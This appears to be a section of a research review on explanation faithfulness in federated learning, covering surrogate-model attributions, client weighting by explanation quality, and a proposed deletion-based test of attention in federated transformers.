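### Why agreement does not establish faithfulness

The surrogate adds a step at which an explanation can go wrong. Wasif and colleagues prove that, under favourable assumptions, the best surrogate gives the same output probabilities as the main model on the client's data, but it may still rely on different features. If "waste" and "awful" always occur together in a client's reviews, the main model can rely on "waste" and the surrogate on "awful" without their predictions on those reviews differing. Attributions that are perfectly faithful to the surrogate would then identify the wrong word for the main model.

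The penalty doesn't correct this, because it moves the surrogate towards the shared explanation without changing the main model. If the surrogate's explanation was already right, any change makes it worse. A change can help only if the shared explanation is closer to the truth. That is possible, since the median of several noisy estimates is often more accurate than a single estimate, but the flat deletion scores don't show any such improvement.

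Deletion tests on the main model could detect a misleading surrogate. Wasif and colleagues define their scores by the confidence in the target class but don't specify whether that confidence comes from the main model or the surrogate. If it comes from the surrogate, the scores can't be used to tell whether the surrogate is misleading. Wasif and colleagues rightly caution that alignment doesn't guarantee causal faithfulness.

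Another approach is to weight clients by explanation quality, as iFLASH does. Shahid and Mehboob similarly suggest giving more weight to clients whose gradients point in consistent directions. If the parameter average uses such weights, they change what the shared model learns, which xFedAlign's penalty can't do.

Whether that helps depends on how quality is measured. A score that rewards typical or smooth heat maps would reduce the influence of clients with unusual data, such as client C, and could make the shared model worse for them. A score based on deleting features would come closer to measuring faithfulness, but only to each client's own model, and the average of those models may work differently.

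### A test for attention in federated transformers

None of these four studies reports results on attention weights. Shahid and Mehboob leave attention-based explanations and transformers as an open question, and Wasif and colleagues used convolutional networks for images and text and small feed-forward networks for tables. *FedTP* and *FedFrozen* studied attention in federated transformers but did not test its causal importance.

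A direct test could use a transformer that classifies texts:

1. Train the model on pooled data, with FedAvg on evenly divided data, and with FedAvg on uneven data. Repeat each version with several random seeds and several divisions of the data.
2. On the same test texts, rank the words by attention, using both single heads and rollout.
3. Delete the most attended words first, then repeat with the least attended first, and take the difference in how far the model's confidence falls.
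4. Rescale each result as Edin and colleagues propose, so that the models can be compared.
5. In the heads with the largest weights, set the weight on the top word to zero, rescale the others and compare the effect with that of removing a random word's weight.

The version with evenly divided data is essential for separating the effect of averaging from that of uneven data. The comparison also needs to control for accuracy, because a federated model trained on very uneven data will usually be less accurate, and a poor model may have less faithful attention however it was trained. A fairer comparison would use a copy of the pooled model saved early in training, when it is only as accurate as the federated one.

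If the attention maps changed but the deletion results didn't, uneven data would have changed what the model uses without making attention a worse guide to it. If the deletion results fell only with uneven data, the next step would be to multiply each attention weight by the length of its transformed value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT. If the results then recovered, that would suggest that the clients' value matrices had drifted in a way that the attention weights alone don't show. If they stayed low, the cause might be the direction of those vectors or mixing between words in earlier layers, and patching activations layer by layer could help locate it.
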